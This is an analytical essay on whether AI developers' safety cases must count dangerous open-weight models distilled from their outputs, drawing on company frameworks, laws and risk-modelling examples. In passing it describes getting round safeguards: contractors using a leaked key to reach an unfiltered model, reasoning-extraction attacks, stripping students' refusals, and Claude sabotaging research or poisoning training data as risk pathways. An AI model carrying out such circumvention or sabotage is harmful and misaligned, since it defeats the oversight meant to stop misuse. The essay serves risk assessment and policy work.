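Anthropic covers stolen weights in much more detail. An appendix to the August report lists ten controls, including limits on how much data can leave the company's systems, two-person approval for access to weights, and hardware security keys. Anthropic says these controls are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown ways of breaking in. Mowshowitz thinks this is inadequate given how capable Anthropic's internal models have become.

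No similar list exists for distillation, partly because distillation is a different problem from theft. A company can make its weights harder to steal by limiting the data that leaves its servers, but distillation uses the answers that the company sends out as its ordinary business. The harm from a theft is also easier to estimate, because the thief gets the whole model and the developer can test its own copy. A distilled model's ability depends on which questions its maker asked and on further training.

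In the August report, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects weights to become a more attractive target as it closes other ways of using its models without safeguards. It includes its distillation defences among the measures that close them. So Anthropic recognises that theft and distillation can serve the same purpose, although the argument its policy recommends covers theft and not distillation.

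An incident from April 2026 shows how an assessment focused on weights can miss the risk of distillation. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. For about two weeks, they could use it without classifiers blocking biological requests. The Next Web reports that Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody took any weights. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors probably didn't use the model for biological weapons, and says his main worry would be distillation. There is no public evidence that they collected training data, but securing the weights wouldn't have stopped them from doing so, because distillation requires only a model's outputs.

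### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse and security controls to protect the weights. Its list of systems that may need a new assessment includes unexpectedly capable distilled models, but this covers only OpenAI's own smaller models, not those that other companies train on its models' outputs.

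OpenAI followed the same pattern in the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025. To argue that it had limited the biological risk, it described refusal training, monitors that check conversations, bans, and security for the weights. All of these protect either OpenAI's service or the weights.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would announce it publicly. The framework doesn't make an exception for rival models trained on OpenAI's own outputs, so the release of an unauthorised copy could lead OpenAI to weaken the safeguards on the original model.

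Hiding a model's reasoning from customers is one of the main defences against copying. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it named "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the reasoning. The company can have both commercial and safety motives, but a measure chosen to protect a commercial lead isn't necessarily strong enough to support a claim about catastrophic risk.

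The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks. For each, the company recommends a level of security against theft of the model's weights. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, the company prepares a safety case arguing that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The framework describes theft as a way to obtain a dangerous capability without those safeguards, but has no similar analysis of copying a model by training another on its answers.

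Google's security researchers have discussed distillation elsewhere, mainly as a threat to AI companies. The Hacker News (2026), reporting on the attack on Gemini that used more than 100,000 prompts, quotes them as saying that model extraction and distillation "do not typically represent a risk to average users". That is probably true of people who use Gemini, since copying the model doesn't expose their data or interrupt their service. But the statement doesn't address whether the student could help someone harm people who have never used Gemini, which a safety case would need to consider.

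All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which treats distillation as a safety problem in an issue brief. The Forum warns that malicious actors who reproduce a model's core capabilities may not reproduce its safety measures, which would increase the risk of misuse. The companies' own frameworks contain no threshold, test or required level of protection for this danger.

### The premise in the published example

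The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, introduced at the start, shows more exactly where a safety argument omits distillation. They measure the risk a model adds by comparison with a world in which its developer never offered it. By that definition, distilled copies should count, because nobody in that world could have trained a student on the model's answers.

The argument that follows is narrower. It estimates risk from how long the safeguards delay novices who use the protected service, so it leaves out novices who download a student model instead.

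To leave distillation out safely, the developer needs a further premise. Let $p_{\text{student}}(t)$ be the chance that a would-be attacker succeeds after spending time $t$ with the best available student. As before, $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ is the chance of success with the protected service. A sufficient condition is

$$p_{\text{student}}(t) \le p_{\text{post}}(t)$$

for every amount of time that an attacker might be willing to spend. If this holds, no attacker would do better by switching to the student, and the original estimate still applies.

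This premise becomes harder to defend as the safeguards improve. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of success without any AI model and a 10 percent chance with the unprotected model (these figures are invented). If the model has weak safeguards, the chance might be 8 percent, and a student that gave the attacker a 4 percent chance would add nothing. If the safeguards are strong, the chance might be only 2 percent, and the same student would double it. A developer with excellent classifiers therefore has more reason to study weak copies than one whose service is easy to misuse.

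Clymer and colleagues wrote their case as an illustration and deliberately limited its scope. A company using the same structure for a real model would need evidence for the missing premise, or would have to show that an equally useful student model would exist without the company's model.

### What the law requires, and from whom

Laws on advanced AI usually cover models whose training used more than a set number of operations, the basic additions and multiplications that a computer performs. This threshold works poorly for distillation, which is meant to produce a capable model with less computation.

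| Law or measure | When it covers a student model | Who has a duty concerning copies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, including the training of any earlier model it builds on | The student's developer, if the student passes the threshold; otherwise neither |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | The teacher was a frontier model, and the student cost more than $5 million in computing | The student's developer, if it had also spent over $100 million on computing for such models |
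| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Apparently the same threshold as California's | As in California |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Roughly $10^{23}$ operations for basic duties; stricter ones presumed above $10^{25}$ | The student's developer; arguably also the teacher's, under a general duty to reduce risk |
| US agencies' advisory on distillation, September 2026 | Not applicable | Neither; it gives the teacher's developer voluntary advice |

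DeepSeek's V3 shows how much a threshold can miss. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations per parameter per token:

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That is about one-thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the higher European one. R1's additional training was small by comparison, so R1 probably falls below both thresholds too. The calculation would have been the same if DeepSeek had copied a dangerous skill into either model.

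### California and New York

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. They must also report certain incidents to the state, including theft of weights that results in death or injury. The law has no equivalent provision for copying a model by training another on its answers.

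The definition of catastrophic risk covers harm to which a developer's model "materially contributes", so a lawyer might argue that a teacher's developer should still consider students. But the definition also requires an incident that involves a frontier model, and a student trained with less than $10^{26}$ operations isn't one. If such a student helped someone make a chemical weapon, the teacher's contribution would probably fall outside the definition, however large it was.

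The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, counted a model as a frontier model if its developer made it by "knowledge distillation" from another frontier model and spent more than $5 million on computing. The act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The developer of such a model would have had safety duties even if the model took little computation to train.

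The clause was a rare attempt to make a student model's legal status depend on its teacher, but it had weaknesses. To apply it, a regulator would have needed to know which model was the teacher, and the accused companies dispute that. The student also had to be smaller than the teacher, and closed developers rarely publish the size of their models. A developer that had not spent $100 million on computing for frontier models would have had no duties anyway.

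Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, appears to have adopted California's definition of a frontier model and dropped the distillation clause. If so, whether a student counts as a frontier model in New York will depend only on how much computation went into training it, as with any other model.

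### The European Union

The EU's AI Act takes some account of distillation. One of its recitals, which are explanatory passages before the rules, says that a model's training computation includes the computation used to generate synthetic data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 take the same approach. In principle, a student's total should therefore include the computation its teacher used to produce the training answers.

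In practice, generating the teacher's answers adds very little computation. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a developer collected 800,000 answers, the size of DeepSeek's own distillation dataset, from a teacher that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as R1 does. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens (an invented figure), generating them would take about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, less than one ten-thousandth of the $10^{25}$ threshold. Processing long prompts would add more, and a closed teacher may be much larger, but the total would usually remain small. The answers are valuable because of the computation that went into training the teacher, which the student's developer didn't have to repeat.

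The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company takes on the legal duties of a provider when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A student built on Qwen counts here as a modified Qwen, wherever its training data came from. The brief training that produced s1 took far less than a third of the computation Alibaba used for the base model. A company could use a similarly small dataset to add a dangerous skill or remove refusals without becoming a provider under this test.

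Providers must also publish a summary of their training content, even for open-weight models. In the Commission's template, they must state whether they used synthetic data, including through distillation, and which available models generated it. This is the most direct disclosure duty in any of these laws, and it falls on the student's developer. But it relies on that developer to name the teacher, and a developer that used fraudulent accounts has a reason not to. A developer that bought conversations from a reseller may also list them as purchased data without naming a teacher.

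The teacher's developer has broader duties if its model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" under the act. It must assess and reduce risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use. Collecting a model's answers is a use of it, so one can read this duty as covering dangerous students trained on those answers. That reading isn't explicit in the act, and developers could reply that the risk stems from the student's release, a decision someone else made.

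Companies can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with these duties. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-offence; and harmful manipulation. The list doesn't include copying a model through its answers, although a company could consider this as a route to one of the four. The code also requires signatories to protect a model's weights from theft, unless the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but it also means that a successful open-weight copy can end the developer's duty to protect the original model's weights.

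### American measures against distillation

The White House memo of April 2026 and the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI both focus on the companies doing the copying. The advisory also recommends defences to American providers, but it doesn't create a legal duty. It doesn't recommend that providers test what a student model could do with what it had already learned from their models' answers.

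The sanctions that officials threatened after Kimi K3's release would penalise a student model's developer for how it obtained its training data. They might discourage copying, but they would not require the developer to add safeguards, and the published weights would remain available. None of the American measures described here legally requires a provider to find out whether an open-weight student of its model is dangerous.

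## Whether a safety case must count forbidden copies, and how it could

A closed model can contribute to harm in two ways. On the direct path, someone misuses the provider's own service. On the distillation path, someone misuses a student model trained on the service's answers. Developers' safety documents deal almost entirely with the direct path, and no law clearly asks for more. Whether a developer can leave it there depends on which of these it claims:

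- People using our service will not raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by more than a stated amount.
- Our decision to offer this model will not raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by more than a stated amount.

A developer can defend the first claim without mentioning student models, but the second is false if a student model raises the chance too far, no matter how well the service's filters work.

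### Responsibility and total risk

The simplest reason to leave copies out is that somebody else makes them. A company that distils a closed model against the provider's terms, often through fraudulent accounts, makes its own decision to publish the copy's weights. On this view, any harm is the fault of that company and of whoever misuses its model, so it does not belong in the provider's safety case.

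This may be a good argument about blame, but a safety case is about how likely harm is. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected harm from a system over a stated period, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. That sum doesn't depend on who is at fault. If a student model gives a terrorist a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance is the same whether or not a court would hold the provider liable.

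A provider can also deserve criticism even though its safety case is sound, for example if it carelessly ignores obvious copying of a model that has no dangerous skills. A provider that doesn't want to answer for student models can therefore limit itself to the first claim, but it can't use its own innocence as evidence for the second.

### Other reasons to leave copies out

Before release, a provider can train a student model of its own, even if it can't see or test a model that another company is training in private. OpenAI did something close to this in a study it described in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). It trained two copies of one pretrained student on a teacher's work on coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy was given the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other only what customers see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use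 of tools.

The first student usually did better after fine-tuning, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After further training, it kept its lead only with the largest amount of computing that OpenAI tested, and fell behind with smaller amounts. This comparison measures what hidden reasoning adds to visible answers. For a safety case, OpenAI would also need to know what the visible answers add, and that requires a third student that learned from neither.

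Once a company publishes a student, the provider can download it like anyone else. Anthropic has tested GLM-5.3, the model it links to Zhipu's copying of cyber skills, and *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the scores. GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack on the software behind Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. In another test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Zhipu used mainly as a grader, solved none of them, so a provider that tested only Opus 4.6 would have missed this skill.

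The provider still can't test student models that companies keep private or that nobody has trained yet. This uncertainty justifies giving a wide range for the risk, but not setting it at zero, particularly in a safety case, where the developer carries the burden of proof.

The student's developer owes its own safety case, but the provider can't assume that the developer will make one, or that it will be any good. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security firm Irregular then found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks in its tests and completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once.

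If each developer leaves the problem to the other, both can also dismiss the same harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds little risk if it merely replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The student's developer could cite the closed teacher as proof that the ability already exists, and the teacher's provider could cite the open student. Each model would then seem to add little risk given the other, although together they had made a dangerous skill available without safeguards. The student's developer would also be misapplying the argument, because a closed model with good filters doesn't make its dangerous skills accessible.

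Some would say that an equally capable open model would arrive anyway, so the student changes only when people get the skill, perhaps by very little. This is a serious argument, but it depends on when that model would arrive, which the provider has to estimate. The argument therefore belongs in the safety case, with evidence, and isn't a reason to leave students out.

The remaining objection is that if providers had to count student models, no useful service might pass. Student models may learn dangerous skills from harmless answers, so a provider that counted them might find that it couldn't safely sell help with ordinary programming. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) gives some support to the worry that a provider could do everything in its power and still fail, since it argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to change the incentives that make copying attractive.

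But a safety case doesn't require zero risk, and most models aren't capable enough to create a dangerous student. If a model is, its provider has options between selling it to everyone and withdrawing it. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only invited customers can use. It has also concluded, for reasons unrelated to copying, that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology skills is through programmes for trusted users. Such restrictions reduce revenue and shut out honest customers. If the risk were still too high with them in place, the developer, its board and governments would have good reason to want to know.

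The objection does show why a developer should report the two paths separately. If the developer published only a total, and most of that total came from the distillation path, better filters would barely change the figure and the developer would have less reason to improve them.

### Reasons to count them

Closed developers can now foresee that others will copy their models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warned that distillation can copy a closed model's capabilities, and listed resistance to it as a research priority. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week for unauthorised distillation. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the company expects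 the attempts to grow more sophisticated. A company that publishes such counts can hardly treat copying as too remote to consider, though the counts don't show how dangerous the resulting models are.

Leaving copies out is also inconsistent with how developers treat other forbidden acts. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build biological weapons with Claude, but the company still estimates the risk that they will. It also assesses the theft of its weights, which is a crime. A provider can block misuse of its own service as it happens, but it has no control over stolen weights and still counts them. Its lack of control over a student model is therefore not a reason to leave copies out.

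Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report includes some risk pathways that are more indirect than distillation, such as Claude sabotaging research inside other AI companies that use it or poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic describes the report as an assessment of its activities as a whole. Those activities include selling answers that other companies train on. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) criticizes current methods more generally for often failing to examine all the direct and indirect ways AI could cause harm.

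The most important reason to count forbidden copies is that a safeguard argument assumes attackers can reach a dangerous skill only through the service. An open-weight student with enough of that skill makes the assumption false. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes the underlying problem as "uneven transferability", meaning that a student can come close to its teacher's ability but fall far short of the controls that surrounded it.

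A developer that makes only the claim about its own service avoids this objection, but readers have to be able to tell which claim it is making. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company policy it assessed a score below 25 percent for defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders could verify. When claims are that vague, a board or a regulator could easily mistake an argument about the service for one about the model's whole effect.

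### Covering only the provider's own service

A developer can write its safety case in one of three ways. The most modest is to cover only direct use of its service and say so. The developer might write, "This case covers people who use our service. It does not estimate the risk from models that others train on our model's answers."

It would need the usual evidence for a safeguard argument, such as how long skilled testers take to get past the filters and how quickly staff respond to new jailbreaks. It would also have to consider students in one respect, because an attacker may be able to develop jailbreaks on a student and then use them on the service. Testers should therefore have access to the best available student.

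The case fails if the safeguards fail, or if jailbreaks pass from a student to the service faster than the developer assumed. It would still hold if a student were dangerous but never affected the service, so nobody could conclude from the case alone that the model is safe to offer. Someone else, perhaps a regulator or government testing body, would have to assess the distillation path.

This version is honest and takes little work, so any developer could adopt it now. But it is a poor basis for deciding to release a model if only the filters block its dangerous skills.

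### Arguing that students will not become dangerous

A more ambitious developer could argue that copiers won't collect enough useful data, or that a student model trained on that data won't be capable enough to help cause a catastrophe, and either argument would be sufficient.

For the first, the developer needs evidence that its defences can withstand a determined company. OpenAI has published some of the most specific figures. Automated attacks that adapted to the model's defences recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0 percent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, OKDIARIO reports that the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

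These are large improvements, but the developer should report how well the best technique works rather than an average success rate, because a copier who finds one technique that works can stop using the others, as the company that tried 12,000 on Claude did. The developer should also report how many traces someone could collect with that technique before it bans the accounts. Even if the 0.2 percent rate applied to every request, a campaign of 151 million requests would yield about 300,000 traces.

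Anthropic says its protection against copying is "roughly as robust" as the filters that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons, according to The Straits Times. The comparison is hard to interpret. A copier needs thousands of successes where a would-be terrorist might need only a few, which favours the defender. But the copier may be a large company that can send millions of requests, while Anthropic designed the biology filters mainly to stop novices. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that Anthropic also doesn't know how long its defences will withstand new techniques.

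Academic tests of defences don't show how well they would work against a real copier. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), researchers had tested them only against a copier who does nothing more than send each prompt once, save the answers and train on them. A real copier could ask the same question many times and keep the best answer.

To show that a student would stay below the danger threshold, the developer would train the most capable student it could. It would start from the best available open-weight model and use at least as much data as the largest known campaign collected. It would then apply reinforcement learning, remove the student's refusals and run the same dangerous-capability tests it uses on its own models. The student would have to stay below the threshold by a margin, because outsiders may find a better training method.

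Anthropic has reported that student models can improve significantly at coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns against Claude collected. A developer that found similar results on dangerous tasks couldn't honestly make this argument for a highly capable teacher model. It might still be able to make the argument for a weaker teacher, or for a skill such as laboratory work in biology, if tests showed that the skill transfers poorly.

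Wei and Shu suggest designing models so that nobody can copy their ability without also copying the internal constraints that keep them stable. The proposal is theoretical, and they have no experiments to support it, so a safety case can't yet rely on it.

### Arguing that students add little

The third option is to accept that a dangerous student may appear and argue that it will add little to the risk that would exist without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues set out the standard method for assessing marginal risk, which they wrote for open models. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In a preliminary analysis, they judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws but considerable risk in non-consensual sexual images.

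Their judgement on software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools. Nobody should carry it over to 2026 without checking, since open models can now write working attacks. The six steps of the method remain useful, and a closed provider could apply them to its students:

| Step | What the provider would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would misuse a student, for what, and with what money and skill |
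| Existing risk | What those people could do with no AI, and with open models that owe nothing to the provider |
| Existing defences | Measures that work whichever model the attacker uses, such as software updates or checks on orders of synthetic DNA |
| Evidence of added risk | How much more a student can do than the best unrelated open model, and how much earlier it arrives |
| Ease of new defences | Whether defenders could use the closed model to fix weaknesses before the student appears |
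| Uncertainty and assumptions | Unknown teachers, purchased transcripts and students that nobody has published |

How much risk the student adds then depends on the baseline, the situation the provider compares it with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1 percent chance of success with no AI, 6 percent with the best open model that never learned from the provider, and 9 percent with the student. The student adds 8 percentage points compared with no AI, and 3 compared with a world in which the provider never offered its model. If the baseline already includes the student, the student adds nothing.

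The second comparison addresses the broader claim because it isolates the effect of the provider's decision. Companies are often unclear about which comparison they use. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) found that developers were inconsistent about whether they compared a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

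A developer could estimate the risk by adapting the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The paper breaks an attack into steps, uses past incidents and expert judgement to estimate each step's probability without AI, and then estimates how AI changes that probability. To apply this to models trained on its own model's outputs, the developer would also need estimates for a world with AI but without that model's influence.

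*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the result should be stated in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a more basic objection. It compares AI developers with laboratories that handle dangerous viruses carelessly. A laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that others are just as careless. A discussion under the post shows how calculating marginal risk can mislead. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 99.2 percent. With only two developers it would still be 96 percent, so each of the three could truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points to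 the total risk.

The same thing can happen gradually. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" to judge each new open-weight release by the previous one, because each step can look small while the total keeps growing. A company may also allow itself to weaken safeguards when a rival has released a similar model without them. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that the company may misjudge the rival's model, and that one careless company can lead many others to lower their standards at once.

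Marginal risk still matters despite these objections, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what difference the release would make. But the resulting world could be unsafe even if that difference is small, so the developer should also state the total risk.

The case would fail if the student were much more useful to attackers than unrelated open models, or arrived much earlier than they would have. It would also fail if the models in the baseline had learned from the provider too. This last possibility may be the hardest to rule out, because current models have so often learned from one another.

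### When to reopen the case

All three versions can go out of date while the model is on sale. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm will follow, and recommends naming in advance which changes would require a new evaluation. Few developers do anything similar. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Meta was the only company reviewed that committed to looking for new risks after release or adding the ones it found to its risk models.

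For distillation, a provider could commit to these triggers:

| Event after release | What the provider should do |
|---|---|
| A copier collects more data than the provider used for its own test student | Train a new test student on at least that much |
| Someone finds a new way to extract reasoning, or the provider learns that a filter was off | Estimate how much text escaped and what a student could learn from it |
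| A much stronger open-weight base model appears | Repeat the student tests with it |
| Someone publishes a likely student with skills near the danger threshold | Remove its refusals, test it and replace the earlier estimate with the result |
| Evidence emerges that a model in the baseline learned from the provider | Remove that model from the baseline and recalculate |
| Jailbreaks developed on a student work on the provider's service | Reassess the direct path |

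Once someone has published a dangerous student, nobody can withdraw it. The provider can still warn the authorities, help software companies fix the flaws that the student finds, and limit what its own next model reveals. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In September, Anthropic reported how well it could attack software, but by then anyone could have downloaded it. The first three triggers are therefore the most useful, because they can occur before anyone publishes a dangerous student.

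### A worked example

Suppose a provider wants to know how likely its new model is to lead to a dangerous open-weight student. All the numbers in this example are invented. The provider considers one company that wants to copy the model and estimates three chances:

- The company collects enough data: 0.9.
- If it does, the student crosses the danger threshold: 0.3.
- If the student crosses the threshold, the company publishes its weights: 0.8.

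The chance of all three is

$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.216$$

or a little over one in five. This is the chance that the dangerous student becomes public. The chance that someone then causes a catastrophe with it would be much lower.

If the provider improves its filters so that they miss 0.1 percent of dangerous requests instead of 1 percent, the result stays at 0.216, because the company is collecting permitted answers, which the filters let through either way. If the student needed the leaked dangerous answers, the second probability would fall somewhat. If the provider instead makes data so hard to collect that the first probability halves to 0.45, the result also halves, to 0.108.

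Suppose the direct path carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe with the old filters and 0.01 percent with the new ones, and a published student would carry a 0.5 percent chance. The distillation path then contributes 0.216 × 0.5, or about 0.108 percent, so the new filters reduce the total risk from about 0.208 to 0.118 percent. This is a 43 percent cut, although a safety case limited to the service would show a cut of 90 percent.

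A provider making the marginal argument would also ask how much earlier the student arrives than an equally capable model otherwise would have. If the answer is four months, the expected advance is 0.216 × 4, or about 0.9 months. That average combines a 78 percent chance of no advance with a 22 percent chance of the full four months, which may be long enough for attackers to exploit flaws that defenders would have fixed by then.

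The provider can't take the four months from estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American systems, as The Straits Times reports, but that is a gap between existing models. The advance is the gap between the student and the model that would have appeared without copying. If that model would have taken three years longer, the expected advance would be 0.216 × 36, or nearly eight months.

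Multiplying the three numbers is correct only if each chance is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. A provider might instead estimate them separately, from how often companies in general collect enough data, produce dangerous students and publish their models. The true chance of all three happening could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. It would be 0 if companies withheld every dangerous student they trained with enough data, and 0.3 if every dangerous student came from a company that had enough data and published it.

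Suppose the provider doesn't know whether the copier is a strong company or a weak one and considers both equally likely:

| | Strong company | Weak company | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects enough data | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Student crosses the threshold | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Publishes the weights | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| All three | 0.495 | 0.028 | 0.26 |

The averages for each step are unchanged, but the chance of succeeding at all three rises from 0.216 to about 0.26, because companies that are more likely to succeed at one step are also more likely to succeed at the others. If strong companies published only 60 percent of their best models while weak companies published everything, the result would fall to about 0.19.

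Dependence also affects how much a defence reduces risk. Suppose new account checks stop the weak company completely but don't hinder the strong one. The average chance of collecting enough data falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but the chance of a dangerous public student falls only from 0.26 to 0.25, because the weak company was unlikely to produce one anyway. A provider that reports a large drop in copying should therefore say which copiers it stopped.

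*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) handles linked factors with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors connected to it. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat such networks as one of several established tools for combining a map of the routes to harm with estimates of how likely they are. A provider could use one to model how a company's resources affect its chance of success at each step, but the provider would still need evidence for the numbers.

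The example has considered only one copier so far, and Anthropic says that seven Chinese companies have distilled Claude since February. If seven companies each had an independent 0.216 chance of publishing a dangerous student, the chance that at least one did would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.216)^7 \approx 0.82$$

If the companies all relied on the same resellers and training methods, they would succeed or fail together, and the figure would stay at 0.216. They share some of these resources, so the answer probably lies in between. Because of this sharing, a provider may reduce the risk more by closing one reseller network that several companies use than by banning any single company's accounts.
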